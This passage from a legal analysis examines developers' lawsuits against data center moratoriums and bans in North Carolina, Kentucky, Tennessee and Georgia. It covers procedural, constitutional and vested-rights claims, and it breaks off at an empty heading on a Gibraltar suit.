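The objection to the ordinance's wording is weak. A moratorium may halt only development approvals, which the North Carolina General Assembly defines as written approvals that a developer needs before starting work. ECO TIP West argues that the county halted the "approval of new zoning regulation." But that phrase comes from a sentence under which the pause expires by February 11, 2027, "or on approval of new zoning regulation[s]," so it describes when the pause ends. Another section applies the pause to all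 development approvals. North Carolina courts read ambiguous land-use rules in favor of the owner, as the state's supreme court reaffirmed in *Schooldev East v. Town of Wake Forest* (2024), but this ordinance is more clumsily worded than ambiguous.

ECO TIP West also relies on a site plan application filed at 3:09 p.m. on February 11, hours before the vote. The statute protects complete applications filed before a moratorium's effective date, but this moratorium took effect the same day. The company acknowledges that the zoning code did not require the review it applied for, though it says staff told it to apply. Even a timely application would normally have to wait until processing resumed. The company argues that the permit choice law lets it proceed without waiting for new rules.

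ECO TIP West's claim to an exemption is stronger. The company submitted invoices for $11.3 million and a list of county and state approvals dating back to January 2022. The county could reply that many of these covered demolition, grading and utility lines, which any heavy industry on the site would have needed. But when the company asked for an exemption in March, the county attorney replied, without giving reasons, that the planning department had found the project not exempt.

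### The ruling

A state judge had ruled for the company by mid-September. Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* describes the decision as an exemption in its headline but as a rejection of the moratorium in its summary. An exemption would free only this project, while voiding the moratorium would free every developer in the county. An exemption is more likely because the headline is more specific and matches one of the company's claims.

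Either way, this appears to be the first court victory for a developer among the ten suits.

Other local governments in the state were already wary of such suits. Sanford and Lee County updated their rules without adopting a moratorium, which they warned would create a "legal quagmire," according to Michaels and Chen. Forsyth County rejected a proposed moratorium at the end of September after the county attorney raised concerns about legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

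### Cave City and the 2024 annexation

Kentucky Industrial Alliance plans a $4.8 billion, 1.2-gigawatt campus on about 600 acres near the entrance to Mammoth Cave National Park, according to Techstrong IT's *AI developer sues Kentucky town that tried to stop data center project*. Cave City adopted a 12-month moratorium on May 20, 2026 (Kentucky League of Cities, 2026). WNKY's *Cave City data center debate* reported that a council member said the city needed time to get its zoning language right.

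The company sued in Barren Circuit Court on June 8, according to Glasgow News 1's *Lawsuit challenges Cave City data center moratorium* (2026). The company asked the judge to make officials consider a development plan it said it had submitted before the moratorium. On June 30 it filed a second suit asking the court to void the city's 2024 annexation of the site, according to Wilson's *Second lawsuit seeks to void Cave City annexation* (2026).

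The company's claim to protection for a pending application depends on what it filed. Wilson reported that the company says it submitted its plans on May 11. WNKY's *Development application details show Cave City project entered formal review process* describes records that date the application to May 18 and list its area as about 381 acres. Both dates are before the moratorium. But the joint city-county planning commission says the application did not include a development plan, so the commission did not have to hold a hearing, according to Glasgow News 1. If that is correct, the company may have filed too little to qualify for protection.

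The company also alleges that the moratorium was arbitrary and adopted in bad faith, and says it spent about $2 million on additional land, according to WNKY's *Lawsuit reveals Cave City Data Center proposal*.

The annexation suit could make these disputes irrelevant. If the court voids the annexation, the site will be outside the city limits, in unincorporated Barren County, where Cave City's moratorium does not apply. Lawyers for both sides agreed at an August hearing that the annexation challenge should go first, Glasgow News 1 reported. The city has also asked the court to dismiss the moratorium suit.

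Even if the company wins on annexation, it would not have permission to build. The planning commission does not plan to act on the application until the litigation ends, and it could still find the application incomplete. Barren County could also adopt its own moratorium, as two other Kentucky counties, Allen and Daviess, have done.

### What a procedural win is worth

A government that loses on procedure can often adopt the same measure again by following the correct steps. In Stokes County, North Carolina, residents challenged a data center approval, and in April 2026 commissioners voided the rezoning because the county had notified residents too late, according to WHQR's *Stokes County voids data center rezoning after lawsuit* (2026). The developer could apply again. The county approved the project again within seven months, and environmental advocates had filed a new suit by November,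 according to Laissle's *Stokes County faces new lawsuit over massive data center project* (2026).

A developer that overturns a moratorium may have little time before the next one. In North Carolina, a county could publish a new notice, hold a hearing a week later and impose a pause of up to 60 days while it prepared a longer one. Before the new pause began, the developer could file a complete application to keep the right to choose the old rules, or obtain a building permit and become exempt. Hut 8 benefited from a similar gap when it filed in Logan County. Such a gap helps a company that has its plans ready, but probably not one that has only a land contract.

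ECO TIP West's apparent exemption gives the company more lasting protection than a ruling that the ordinance was badly written, because the spending and approvals that support the exemption would also count against a new moratorium. The exemption does not help other developers, however, and the ruling came about seven months into a 12-month pause. A 150-day pause adopted on the same day would have expired in July, before the court ruled.

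A developer can also recover attorney's fees. North Carolina courts must award them against a county that violates the permit choice law or an unambiguous limit on its authority, and may award them in other cases. That gives a county a reason to negotiate before it tries again to adopt a pause.

One of ECO TIP West's claims, if a court accepted it, could have prevented the county from adopting the moratorium again, even with better notice or findings. North Carolina law forbids a local government to initiate a down-zoning, such as a reduction in the permitted uses of land, without the written consent of the affected owners. The company argued that the county could not pause development to write rules that it had no right to adopt. But accepting this argument would also leave the state's local governments with few uses for data center moratoriums, which is a reason for courts to be cautious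 about it.

### A checklist for Chatham County

| Requirement | What the county did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and hearing | Called the hearing on January 20 and held it on February 11 | Probably met; the complaint does not challenge the notice |
| Problem | Cited heavy use of electricity and water | Arguable, since the utilities said they could serve the site |
| Alternatives | Stated that it had found none | Probably not met |
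| Approvals covered | Applied the pause to all development approvals | Probably met, despite clumsy wording |
| End date and length | Set a limit of February 11, 2027 | End date met; need for a full year arguable |
| Actions and schedule | Presented four months of study and six to eight months of code changes | Met only if the ordinance itself contains the schedule |
| Existing projects | Refused to exempt ECO TIP West | Probably not met, given the ruling for the company |

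## Due process and equal protection

A ban that complies with every state statute can still violate the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars state and local governments from depriving anyone of property without due process of law or denying anyone the equal protection of the laws. Companies have these rights too. Developers argue under the due process clause that bans are arbitrary, and under the equal protection clause that officials single out data centers. Federal judges usually defer to local governments on both points. For a due process claim, a developer must also show that it had a property right to lose. DC Blox's suit against Nashville ran into trouble over this requirement in October 2026. In its suit against Hawkins County, Tennessee, ExoticRidge challenges a permanent ban under both clauses.

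### How Hawkins County banned data centers

ExoticRidge runs two small Bitcoin mines in Kentucky. A Bitcoin mine is a data center whose computers solve mathematical puzzles to earn new coins. The company does not build AI data centers, but Hawkins County banned data centers of every kind, so a ruling in this case would also affect AI developers.

ExoticRidge planned an eight-megawatt mine in Bulls Gap, a farming community, WPLN reported. A plant there separates natural gas liquids into propane, butane and ethane, and burns off its surplus ethane. In its complaint, filed on March 31, 2026, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, ExoticRidge says the plant's owner suggested using this ethane to power a mine. The company negotiated a contract for the gas and took delivery of two generators in May 2025. It believed it needed no county approval because Hawkins County had no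 zoning code, issued no building permits and called itself a "Constitutional Sanctuary" for property owners.

A local newspaper reported the plan on September 10, 2025, and residents began asking the county to stop it. Six days later, Mayor Mark DeWitte reminded the county attorney and commissioners by email of the county's 2012 vote to adopt the County Powers Act. He called it "the only way I could think of to stop the facility." In a later email, he admitted keeping the act "in my back pocket" to avoid causing a stir.

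Three commissioners visited the site on the afternoon of September 22 without mentioning a ban. The proposal was not on the published agenda, and Will Daugherty, ExoticRidge's chief executive, learned of it about 15 minutes before the commission met that evening. Commissioner Robbie Palmer, who had sent the mayor a draft that day, told the meeting that ExoticRidge had given him no reason to worry, but that the county did not know who else might come. The county attorney questioned whether the county could legally single out one operation before its effects were known. The commission adopted the ban 10–2, with immediate effect and no provision for permits, variances or appeals.

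In October, Mayor DeWitte wrote that the ban would not hold up in court because the county could not ban one industry outright, and in December he called it "totally unconstitutional." DeWitte and the county attorney negotiated a settlement that would have let the mine open. Citizen Tribune's *Hawkins County sued over crypto mining ban* reported that the deal would have exempted ExoticRidge from future county regulations. Without going to court, the county could have enforced the settlement only with a $50 fine when noise exceeded 80 decibels for more than 30 minutes in four hours. The proposal died on February 23, 2026, because no commissioner seconded it.

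ExoticRidge sued five weeks later. In July, with the suit pending, the commission voted 12–0 for a second ban.

Most of this account comes from the company, but much of it consists of officials' own emails and remarks at a recorded meeting. The county will find it easier to dispute what those statements mean than to deny that officials made them.

### The eight claims

ExoticRidge makes two claims under the U.S. Constitution and six under Tennessee law.

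| Claim | Source of law | ExoticRidge's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Due process | Fourteenth Amendment | The ban has no substantial relationship to public health, safety or welfare |
| Equal protection | Fourteenth Amendment | The county bans data centers but not similar or more disruptive industries |
| Law of the land | Tennessee Constitution | The ban is an arbitrary restriction of property and liberty |
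| Equal protection | Tennessee Constitution | No reasonable and substantial difference separates the mine from permitted industries |
| Vested rights | Tennessee case law and statute | The company invested in reliance on the county's stated policy |
| Exclusionary zoning | Tennessee case law | A total exclusion of a lawful business is presumptively invalid |
| Zoning procedure | County Zoning Act | The county skipped the planning, notice and hearing that zoning requires |
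| Open meetings | Open Meetings Act | The agenda did not mention the ban |

The company asks the court to declare the ban invalid, or at least to stop the county from enforcing it against this project. It also wants attorney's fees and damages, and estimates its lost profits at about $120,000 a month since the ban. That estimate is probably too high for the first few months, because the state did not issue the mine's air pollution permit until January 7, 2026.

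### Whether the ban is zoning under another name

ExoticRidge's strongest claim is probably about zoning procedure. Before a Tennessee county can zone land, it must set up a planning commission, prepare a zoning plan, publish notice and hold a public hearing. ExoticRidge says Hawkins County did none of this. In *Tinsley Properties v. Grundy County*, decided on February 25, 2026, the Tennessee Supreme Court reaffirmed that a local government cannot avoid these safeguards by "labeling a zoning act a mere exercise of police power." A court must therefore look at what a measure does. ExoticRidge argues that prohibiting a use of land on every parcel in the county is zoning.

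The county can reply that the County Powers Act gives it another way to act, by letting counties without zoning use certain city powers. These include the power to prohibit businesses and uses of property that harm, or are liable to harm, residents' health, comfort, safety or welfare. *Tinsley* cannot mean that every limit on land use is zoning, because the act would then have little effect.

The dispute then depends on whether the county was suppressing a harm or planning its land. A noise limit at the property line would clearly address a harm, but a ban on every data center, however quiet, looks more like a decision about which industries belong in the county. Palmer's emails make it harder for the county to argue that it was suppressing a harm, because he acknowledged before the vote that he had found "zero literature" describing Bitcoin mining as a nuisance.

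The county's lawyers seem to have recognized the weakness. The Southern Environmental Law Center is helping to defend the suit, and its attorneys recommended more specific language about what the county did and why, according to SuperTalk 92.9's *Hawkins County leaders address ongoing data mining center lawsuit*. They also wanted commissioners to make clear that the county has power over harmful land uses. Such wording would help place the ban under the County Powers Act, unless a court decided that a countywide prohibition is zoning whatever the county's reasons.

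According to ExoticRidge, Tennessee courts also presume that a total ban is invalid, and the government must then show that it promotes health, safety or welfare. Under federal law, the developer would bear the burden of proof. But exclusionary zoning claims can fail even when a developer wins on other grounds. In a case over Nashville ordinances that affected a planned landfill, Judge Patricia Cottrell of the Tennessee Court of Appeals upheld a ruling that the ordinances were unconstitutional but not exclusionary. Hawkins County would find it harder to deny that its ban is exclusionary, because the ban is total on its face.

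The open meetings claim is simpler, but winning it would help ExoticRidge less. Tennessee requires local governments to publish an agenda at least 48 hours before a regular meeting and forbids them to withhold items from it to avoid disclosure. The mayor had raised the County Powers Act six days before the vote, which suggests that officials could have listed the subject. The county can answer that Palmer did not circulate a draft until about 1 p.m. on the day of the meeting. Even if ExoticRidge wins, the county could largely cure the problem by holding a properly announced second vote, and the July ban may already have done so.

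If the federal judge rejects both constitutional claims, ExoticRidge may have to start again in state court with its state-law claims, which are probably stronger. The judge could instead strike down the ban under state law without deciding the constitutional claims. Federal courts often prefer to avoid a constitutional question when another ground will settle the case.

### What counts as property

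A due process claim requires a protected interest. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a case about a college teacher whose contract had ended, the Supreme Court held that a person must have a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to a benefit, not just a desire for it or an expectation of receiving it. That entitlement usually comes from state law.

Land and leases are property, but a developer may not have a property interest in a permit it has not yet received. In the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, a developer has a property interest in an approval only if officials must grant it once the developer meets the written requirements. The court applied this rule in *EJS Properties v. City of Toledo* (2012), where a developer wanted land rezoned for a school. A council member had asked the developer for a $100,000 donation to a retirement fund, but the court held that the developer had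 no property interest in the rezoning because the council had discretion to refuse it.

The rule gives developers a reason besides speed to prefer by-right zoning. A company that meets a by-right code's standards can claim an entitlement, while one that needs a special use permit often cannot. Local governments that replace by-right approval with case-by-case permits therefore leave fewer future developers with due process claims.

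The developer in *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metro. Gov't of Nashville*, the Sixth Circuit's August 2026 decision on ripeness, was in a strong position on this point. According to Judge Hermandorfer's opinion, the company owned its parcel in the city's East Bank district and had filed an application that followed all the zoning rules.

ExoticRidge's position is less clear. It needed no county permit, so it cannot claim an entitlement to one. It must argue that owning or leasing land includes the right to use it for any lawful business, at least in a county without zoning. But the complaint describes the site as part of the gas plant's property and does not state whether ExoticRidge owns or leases it. Citizen Tribune reported that the company had bought the land. If so, ExoticRidge can fix the problem by stating this in the complaint and providing the deed. If it has only contracts for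 gas and a place to put its generators, the county can argue that the company lost a business opportunity and not property.

The county has little chance of winning on ripeness. The resolution provides no permit, variance or appeal that ExoticRidge could have sought first, so the ban is already the county's final decision.

### The dismissal of DC Blox's suit

In October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed DC Blox's challenge to Nashville's data center moratorium, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about its property interest, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. Akers's *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* describes the suit as "largely dismissed." The judge also refused to block the city's measures while the case continued.

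DC Blox wanted to build two data centers on more than 23 acres next to the Nashville Zoo. On July 21, Nashville's Metro Council unanimously paused data center permits until December 1 and passed strict permanent rules on where and how companies may build data centers, Nashville Scene reported. DC Blox sued over both votes, alleging violations of due process and equal protection and claiming a vested right under Tennessee law, according to Techstrong IT.

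The timing of the purchase may explain the confusion over property. DC Blox applied for a building permit on May 29, according to a note by the city's zoning administrator quoted in the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Nashville data center moratorium expiring as fight over zoo project reignites*. It did not buy the land until July, for $23 million, The Nashville Focal reported. The company could therefore base a property claim on its ownership of the land, on whatever right it had to buy the land when it applied, or on a right to have Metro review its application under the old rules.

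Each of these three interests has a different weakness. Ownership is clearly property, but an owner has no general right to keep the zoning in place at purchase. A right to buy is more limited, and the purchase went ahead anyway. A right to the old rules would help most, because it would allow the data centers to be built, but DC Blox has to prove that this right exists. If the complaint switches among the three, a judge cannot tell what Metro took away.

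In the Nashville landfill case, the court agreed that the ordinances were unconstitutional and awarded the company attorney's fees. But it refused to award damages or to bar the city from enforcing the ordinances against the company, because the company had only a limited interest in the land. Many data center developers hold only options or conditional contracts when a moratorium takes effect, so they too could win the constitutional argument and be denied both remedies.

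An equal protection claim does not require a property interest, so if the dismissal covered that claim, the judge must have had reasons for rejecting it other than a flaw in the property interest. The dismissal is therefore weak evidence that moratoriums are constitutional, and better evidence that developers must identify their property precisely.

The judge dismissed the suit without prejudice, so the company could refile. Byrom reported that DC Blox had 21 days to clarify three of its nine claims. The Nashville Focal called the hearing set for December 1 an appeal, but DC Blox had more likely filed a revised complaint or asked the judge to reconsider. An appeal would go to the Sixth Circuit, not to a judge in Nashville.

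Two days later, the zoning appeals board ruled against DC Blox, even though the city's own zoning administrator had concluded that the old rules applied to the project. The zoo and Metro council member Courtney Johnston had challenged that conclusion, according to *Zoo-Area Data Center Faces Setback* (Elliott, 2026).

The ruling hurts the federal case if DC Blox claims a property right in the old rules. It matters less if the claim is based on ownership, but DC Blox would then have to show that the new rules themselves are irrational, which is much harder than showing that they came too late.

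### Why officials need not notify each developer

Due process has a procedural side and a substantive side. The procedural side requires a government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes their property. Hawkins County probably did not violate this requirement under federal law, even though ExoticRidge had only about 15 minutes' warning.

Due process requires a hearing for decisions about particular people, but not for legislation. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court required a hearing for landowners whom the city had charged for paving their street, because the city had to decide how much each of them owed. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it required none when Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver. A government cannot hear everyone whom a general rule affects, but people who dislike the rule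 can vote out the officials who adopted it.

A ban on all data centers is written as a general rule, but ExoticRidge could argue that the county was really deciding one company's case. The mayor had looked for a way to stop "the facility," only one project was then under discussion, and the commission acted twelve days after the public learned of it. Palmer's remark about who else might come helps the county, since it shows that at least one supporter was thinking of future projects.

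ExoticRidge bases its federal due process claim mainly on the ban's lack of justification and challenges the missing notice under state law. This is sensible because state statutes give the public a right to notice of legislation that the federal Constitution does not.

Other developers may have better procedural claims if officials stopped processing a particular application, because refusing to act on a complete by-right application is a decision about one applicant under existing rules. That claim is harder to make under a moratorium because a moratorium changes the rules for everyone.

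### Whether a ban is arbitrary

Substantive due process limits what a government may do even after proper notice and a hearing. The test for zoning comes from *Euclid* (1926), in which Ambler Realty challenged an Ohio village's limits on industrial use of its land, saying they had cut the land's value by about three-quarters. The Supreme Court upheld the zoning and held that zoning is unconstitutional only if it is "clearly arbitrary and unreasonable" and has no substantial relation to public health, safety, morals or general welfare.

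ExoticRidge quotes the second half of this standard and argues that the county had no evidence of harm. The off-grid mine would need no new water service or roads, and the company says it would reduce the flare's noise and light. Any expansion would add at most one generator and require another state permit. On these facts, the county's concern about "massive amounts of electrical energy" does not apply to this project.

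But federal judges now apply *Euclid* leniently, through rational basis review. They ask whether the government could reasonably have believed the measure would serve a legitimate purpose. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a legislature does not need evidence for its choice and that its actual motives are irrelevant. The challenger must disprove every reason that might support the law, including those no official mentioned.

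Noise is enough of a reason under this test. Citizen Tribune reported that several homes and a church stand within 1,000 feet of the site. The mine's generators and cooling fans would run day and night. The 80-decibel threshold in the failed settlement was 25 decibels above the outdoor level that the Environmental Protection Agency recommends, a difference most people would hear as more than five times as loud. The threshold makes residents' concern reasonable, although it does not show how noisy the mine would have been.

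ExoticRidge can object that the county could have limited noise directly. DeWitte acknowledged in September 2025 that the county had no noise rules. A noise limit that applied to every business would have been better policy, but rational basis review does not require a government to choose the least restrictive rule, and a law may cover some harmless businesses along with harmful ones. An eight-megawatt, off-grid data center is close to the most harmless example a developer could bring to court, and the challenge may still fail.

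The mayor's emails are also less useful than they look. DeWitte's opinion on the law carries little weight in court, as do the Hill County officials' remarks about their moratorium. Palmer's admission that he had found no literature on nuisance carries a little more weight because it concerns a fact, but a county that does not need evidence can still win despite such an admission.

Temporary moratoriums are easier to defend than Hawkins County's ban. A government can justify a pause by saying it needs time to study data centers, which is a legitimate purpose even if the study finds little harm. Hawkins County cannot use this argument because it studied nothing and set no end date. If its ban survives a federal due process claim, most one-year moratoriums should too. A ruling against the county would put permanent bans, such as the one in Trenton, Ohio, at the greatest legal risk.

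### Singling out an industry

Equal protection requires a government to treat similar people alike, or to have a reason for treating them differently. Courts apply rational basis review to a law that distinguishes data centers from factories, and stricter tests to laws that classify people by race or sex.

ExoticRidge's evidence of unequal treatment is more specific than most developers'. The company says Hawkins County has a glass factory, an explosives plant and a 452-acre silica mine, and restricts none of them. Its best comparison is with Holston Electric Cooperative, which is installing generators that will burn ethane from the same plant as ExoticRidge's. ExoticRidge says the cooperative's generators will run continuously and be about as loud as its own. If noise from ethane generators justifies a ban, the county should have to explain why it allowed the cooperative's.

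The county may rationally tolerate noise from the cooperative that it would not accept from a Bitcoin mine, because the cooperative supplies electricity to local homes and businesses, while the mine uses electricity and employs few people. The glass factory and the explosives plant may also employ far more people than the mine. The Supreme Court has long let governments address one problem at a time, so leaving other noisy industries alone is not by itself a violation.

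Developers can find some hope in *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), one of the few cases in which a local land-use decision failed rational basis review. A Texas city required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, but not for hospitals, nursing homes or apartment buildings. The city cited crowding and traffic, but the Supreme Court found that these concerns applied equally to the buildings that needed no permit. It concluded that the requirement rested on prejudice, and that neighbors' negative attitudes or unsupported fears could not justify it.

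ExoticRidge's case follows the same pattern. The county allowed other noisy industries, and the mayor complained in private that residents were objecting to a company they knew almost nothing about. One objection was that noise would reduce dairy cows' milk production, but DeWitte pointed out that there were no dairy cows near the site. Ben Stormes, a Beacon Center attorney, told Citizen Tribune that a government cannot ban a lawful industry "because it is unpopular." *Cleburne* supports that principle. Under the same ruling, voters have no more power than a council to deny equal protection, so the size of the majority in Trenton's referendum is not a defense.

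However, judges have rarely extended *Cleburne* to ordinary businesses. Unlike cryptocurrency miners, the residents of the group home belonged to a group with a long history of mistreatment. Fears about noise from a Bitcoin mine also have more evidence behind them than the fears Cleburne's officials cited. A court would probably uphold the ban against an equal protection claim, though Holston's generators make that claim stronger than ExoticRidge's due process claim.

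### When the target is one company

A developer can also allege that officials singled it out. The Supreme Court approved such "class of one" claims in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). The village had demanded a 33-foot easement to connect Grace Olech's home to its water supply, although it had asked other owners for 15 feet. The Court allowed her suit to proceed because she alleged that the village had intentionally treated her differently from similar owners without a rational basis.

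The difficult part is finding another person or company that matches the plaintiff in every respect that matters to the decision. In the Sixth Circuit, the plaintiff must also either disprove every conceivable reason for the difference in treatment or show that ill will motivated it. Officials' emails are more useful here, because motive can matter.

ExoticRidge alleges that the county intentionally treated it differently, and the mayor's first email supports this. But ill will is harder to prove because Palmer and DeWitte both expressed doubts about the case against the company, and DeWitte tried to settle with it. ExoticRidge also has no other data center to compare itself with, since the county banned them all.

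DC Blox alleges that Metro treated another pending data center application differently, according to Techstrong IT, and calls the moratorium a "targeted attack." This comparison is stronger than the one between a Bitcoin mine and a glass factory, because both applications are for data centers in the same city. Metro could still argue that the sites are zoned differently, that one application was more complete, or that only one of the projects would be next to a zoo.

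Strong evidence that officials targeted a particular project may not be enough to win an equal protection claim if they acted through a general rule. In *Loesel v. City of Frankenmuth* (2012), landowners had a deal to sell their property for a Walmart, and the Michigan city responded by limiting the size of stores. A jury found for the landowners on a class-of-one claim, but the Sixth Circuit threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. A council that adopts a data center moratorium in response to one project can likewise defend it as a general rule without mentioning that project.

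In its suit against the city of Imperial, in Southern California, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing focuses on officials' motives, accusing them of retaliation and of obstructing its data center in bad faith. Courts defer much less to the government on a retaliation claim than under rational basis review, because a government may not punish someone for protected speech or for going to court, even through a decision it could otherwise justify. But the company must prove that its speech or lawsuit caused the obstruction. Officials who opposed the data center from the start can argue that they would have obstructed it anyway.

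## Earlier assurances and the right to finish a project

Even a valid moratorium may not bind a developer whose project was far enough along before the moratorium was adopted. Shadowbox Studios makes this argument against DeKalb County, Georgia, whose planning staff told the company three times in writing that the zoning allowed a data center. Raeden makes a similar argument in Gibraltar, Michigan, but relies on an application it filed before the city's moratorium.

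### Vested rights and estoppel

Buying land does not give an owner the right to keep its zoning. The Texas Supreme Court said so in *City of University Park v. Benners* (1972), and other states start from the same principle. The main exception is a vested right to finish a project under the old rules. In most states, a developer gains that right only after receiving a building permit and doing substantial work. In a few states, including Texas, the developer gains it by filing an application.

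Estoppel depends on what officials said, not on how far the project has gone. A court can hold a government to an assurance if someone reasonably relied on it and would be harmed if the government went back on it. ExoticRidge relies on similar assurances in its vested rights claim in Tennessee. Judges are reluctant to apply estoppel against governments, because otherwise a planner who misread the code could bind the government to an assurance that contradicts the law.

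Neither doctrine guarantees approval. A council can still refuse a special use permit to a developer with a right to the old code if that code allowed refusal.

### When rights vest in Georgia, Michigan and Texas

Georgia combines the two doctrines. In *Barker v. Forsyth County* (1981), a landowner wanted to build an alpine slide on land zoned for agriculture and said county officials had told him he could. The Georgia Supreme Court held that an owner acquires a vested right by spending substantial sums in reliance on the existing zoning, officials' assurances and the probability of getting a permit. The case could go to trial because the parties disputed what officials had said and how much the owner had spent.

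A Georgia developer can also gain a vested right by filing a proper permit application. Under *WMM Properties v. Cobb County* (1986), officials must decide the application using the rules in force when the developer filed it.

In *Brown v. Carson* (2022), the court limited when property owners can rely on officials' assurances. A planning director had confirmed that a property's zoning allowed 9,000-square-foot lots, and the owner then spent $83,000. The court held that the director had made a neutral statement of the current zoning rather than an assurance, and that the owner could have looked up the zoning. Under a Georgia statute, officials who exceed their powers also cannot bind the public.

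Michigan protects developers much later in a project. *City of Lansing v. Dawley* (1929) requires substantial work on the project itself, and the state's court of appeals treated a building permit as a prerequisite in *Schubiner v. West Bloomfield Township* (1984). The work must also make a tangible change to the land. The Michigan Supreme Court said in *Gackler Land Co. v. Yankee Springs Township* (1986) that ordering plans, surveying a site and removing old buildings are not enough.

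Michigan courts make two narrow exceptions. They may hold a local government to its earlier assurances in exceptional circumstances, as in *Pittsfield Township v. Malcolm* (1965), where the township had issued a permit for a dog kennel and the owners had built it. They may also disregard a zoning change that officials made in bad faith and with unjustified delay, according to *Landon Holdings v. Grattan Township* (2003).

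Texas has the earliest and clearest rule. Under chapter 245 of its Local Government Code, a local government must judge a permit application by the rules in force when the developer first filed it, and those rules also govern every later permit for the project. The filing must give fair notice of the project and the type of permit the developer wants. Filing a development plan or an application to divide land into lots can also set the date that determines which rules apply. Under the state's moratorium statute for cities, a moratorium does not affect rights under chapter 245.

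However, Texas courts rarely hold a city to its officials' mistakes. In *City of White Settlement v. Super Wash* (2006), the city had approved plans for a car wash that violated a fence requirement. The Texas Supreme Court let the city enforce the requirement anyway.

### What DeKalb County told Shadowbox

Shadowbox owns about 155 acres of light industrial land in south DeKalb County through an affiliate, Henrico 183. It planned to expand its film studio there, then switched to a data center. DeKalb County's *Planning Department Staff Analysis* (2026) reproduces the company's administrative appeal and most of the correspondence behind it.

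| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Shadowbox buys the land |
| September 1, 2022 | County issues a land development permit for a film studio |
| June 16, 2023 | Senior planner writes that light industrial zoning would allow a data center by right |
| March 22, 2024 | Shadowbox asks Georgia Power for 651 megawatts |
| April 12, 2024 | Zoning administrator writes that a data center would count as a communication utility or a warehouse, both of which the zoning allows |
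| July 17, 2024 | Shadowbox's board drops the studio in favor of a data center |
| February 24, 2025 | County issues a zoning certification letter that, according to Shadowbox, says the site's zoning allows a data center |
| July 3, 2025 | Staff agree to meet the company on July 17 |
| July 8, 2025 | Commissioners adopt the moratorium |
| March 6, 2026 | Shadowbox applies to change its permit from a studio to a data center |
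| June 12, 2026 | Staff tell Shadowbox that the moratorium stopped them from accepting the application |

Shadowbox sued in August 2026 for $30 million. WSB-TV reported that the county commissioners had never approved the planning department's written assurances. The company says it has spent $36.7 million on the data center since its board dropped the studio.

The county denies that its staff's messages created a vested right. On June 11, after reviewing the company's evidence, a county attorney told Shadowbox's lawyer that he remained "unpersuaded." Planning staff then recommended that the Zoning Board of Appeals reject the appeal, partly because they thought the board was the wrong place to decide vested rights. 95.5 WSB's *Plans for massive metro Atlanta data center hit another roadblock* (2026) reported that the board upheld the refusal in September. One member, Eric Hubbard, said the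 board was "not the proper venue." The board's decision therefore gives little indication of who should win in court. Shadowbox's suit was still pending in DeKalb County Superior Court at the time of that report.

### How strong Shadowbox's claim is

Shadowbox can distinguish its case from *Brown*. The property owner there asked about a rule already in the code. DeKalb County's code did not mention data centers, so Shadowbox could not look up the answer and had to ask the county to interpret the code. The county also answered in writing, which avoids the dispute in *Barker* about what officials had said.

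The two emails are weaker assurances than the company suggests. In June 2023, its consultant asked about "a client" that wanted to build a data center, without naming a site or a size. In the first reply, the senior planner raised noise, cooling and energy use, and said an amendment to the code would be useful in the near future. The April 2024 answer depended on "the specifics of the data center," and the consultant's question had given none. A planner who says a district allows data centers has not necessarily approved a 651-megawatt campus.

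The certification letter is better evidence because it concerns the company's own site. But the request for it listed only one of the project's two parcels. The county's interim planning director also said in reply to the request that staff were studying the effects of allowing data centers throughout the county. Shadowbox therefore knew that new rules were possible, but not that a moratorium was coming.

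The dates of the company's payments matter too. Its spreadsheet divides into three periods:

| Period | Amount |
|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025, mostly before the certification letter | $22.1 million |
| April to July 2025, after the letter and mostly before the moratorium | $4.7 million |
| August 2025 to March 2026, after the moratorium | $9.9 million |

Shadowbox will struggle to count the last $9.9 million it spent, because by then it knew that the county had stopped accepting applications. If a court accepted only the letter as an assurance, the relevant spending could fall to about $5 million, which is still far more than the $83,000 in *Brown*.

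The county can also question what Shadowbox spent the money on. About $31.8 million of the total went to hard costs, which normally means physical work. Shadowbox argues that everything it spent after dropping the studio was for the data center. But in its resolution, the board also told company officers to cancel studio contracts to limit "ongoing expenditures," so some of the early payments may have covered the end of the studio work.

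The timing of the application hurts Shadowbox more. If Shadowbox had filed a proper application before July 8, 2025, it could have relied on *WMM Properties* without proving an assurance. The company says that it needed a preliminary meeting before it could apply and that staff deliberately scheduled the meeting for after the vote. The dates are consistent with that accusation but do not prove it, since staff may have offered the next available date.

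Shadowbox's fallback argument is that no valid moratorium existed when it submitted its application in March 2026, partly because the text makes no exception for owners with vested rights. It also challenges the repeated extensions. Commissioners voted 5 to 2 on June 9 to extend the moratorium to September 30, then voted down the proposed data center rules two weeks later, according to DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment Update*. The moratorium now runs until March 30, 2027, according to Capital B, which is almost 21 months after it began.

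Shadowbox probably has enough evidence for a trial under *Barker*. The outcome may depend on whether planning staff had the power to interpret the code for a use it did not list. If they did, the county will find it hard to dismiss the letter as one official's opinion. Otherwise, the statute on officials' powers could defeat the claim, however much the company spent.

### The second company in DeKalb County

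A second developer says the county's planning department also promised it the right to build, according to WSB-TV's *Another company says DeKalb leaders promised they could build a data center* (2026). The report does not name the company, and only Shadowbox had sued by then.

The company is probably PCC-DeKalb, which proposed a campus on 95 acres in Ellenwood, in the same commission district. On August 13, two days after the report, commissioners rejected its application for a special land use permit. DeKalb County (2026) describes that application as a request for utility structures on land zoned for residential and mixed use.

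If PCC-DeKalb is the second company, its case is weaker than Shadowbox's because it needed a permit that commissioners could refuse, so no planner could promise approval. It could still argue that staff had assured it the data center buildings, unlike the utility structures, needed no special permit.

### The Gibraltar suit

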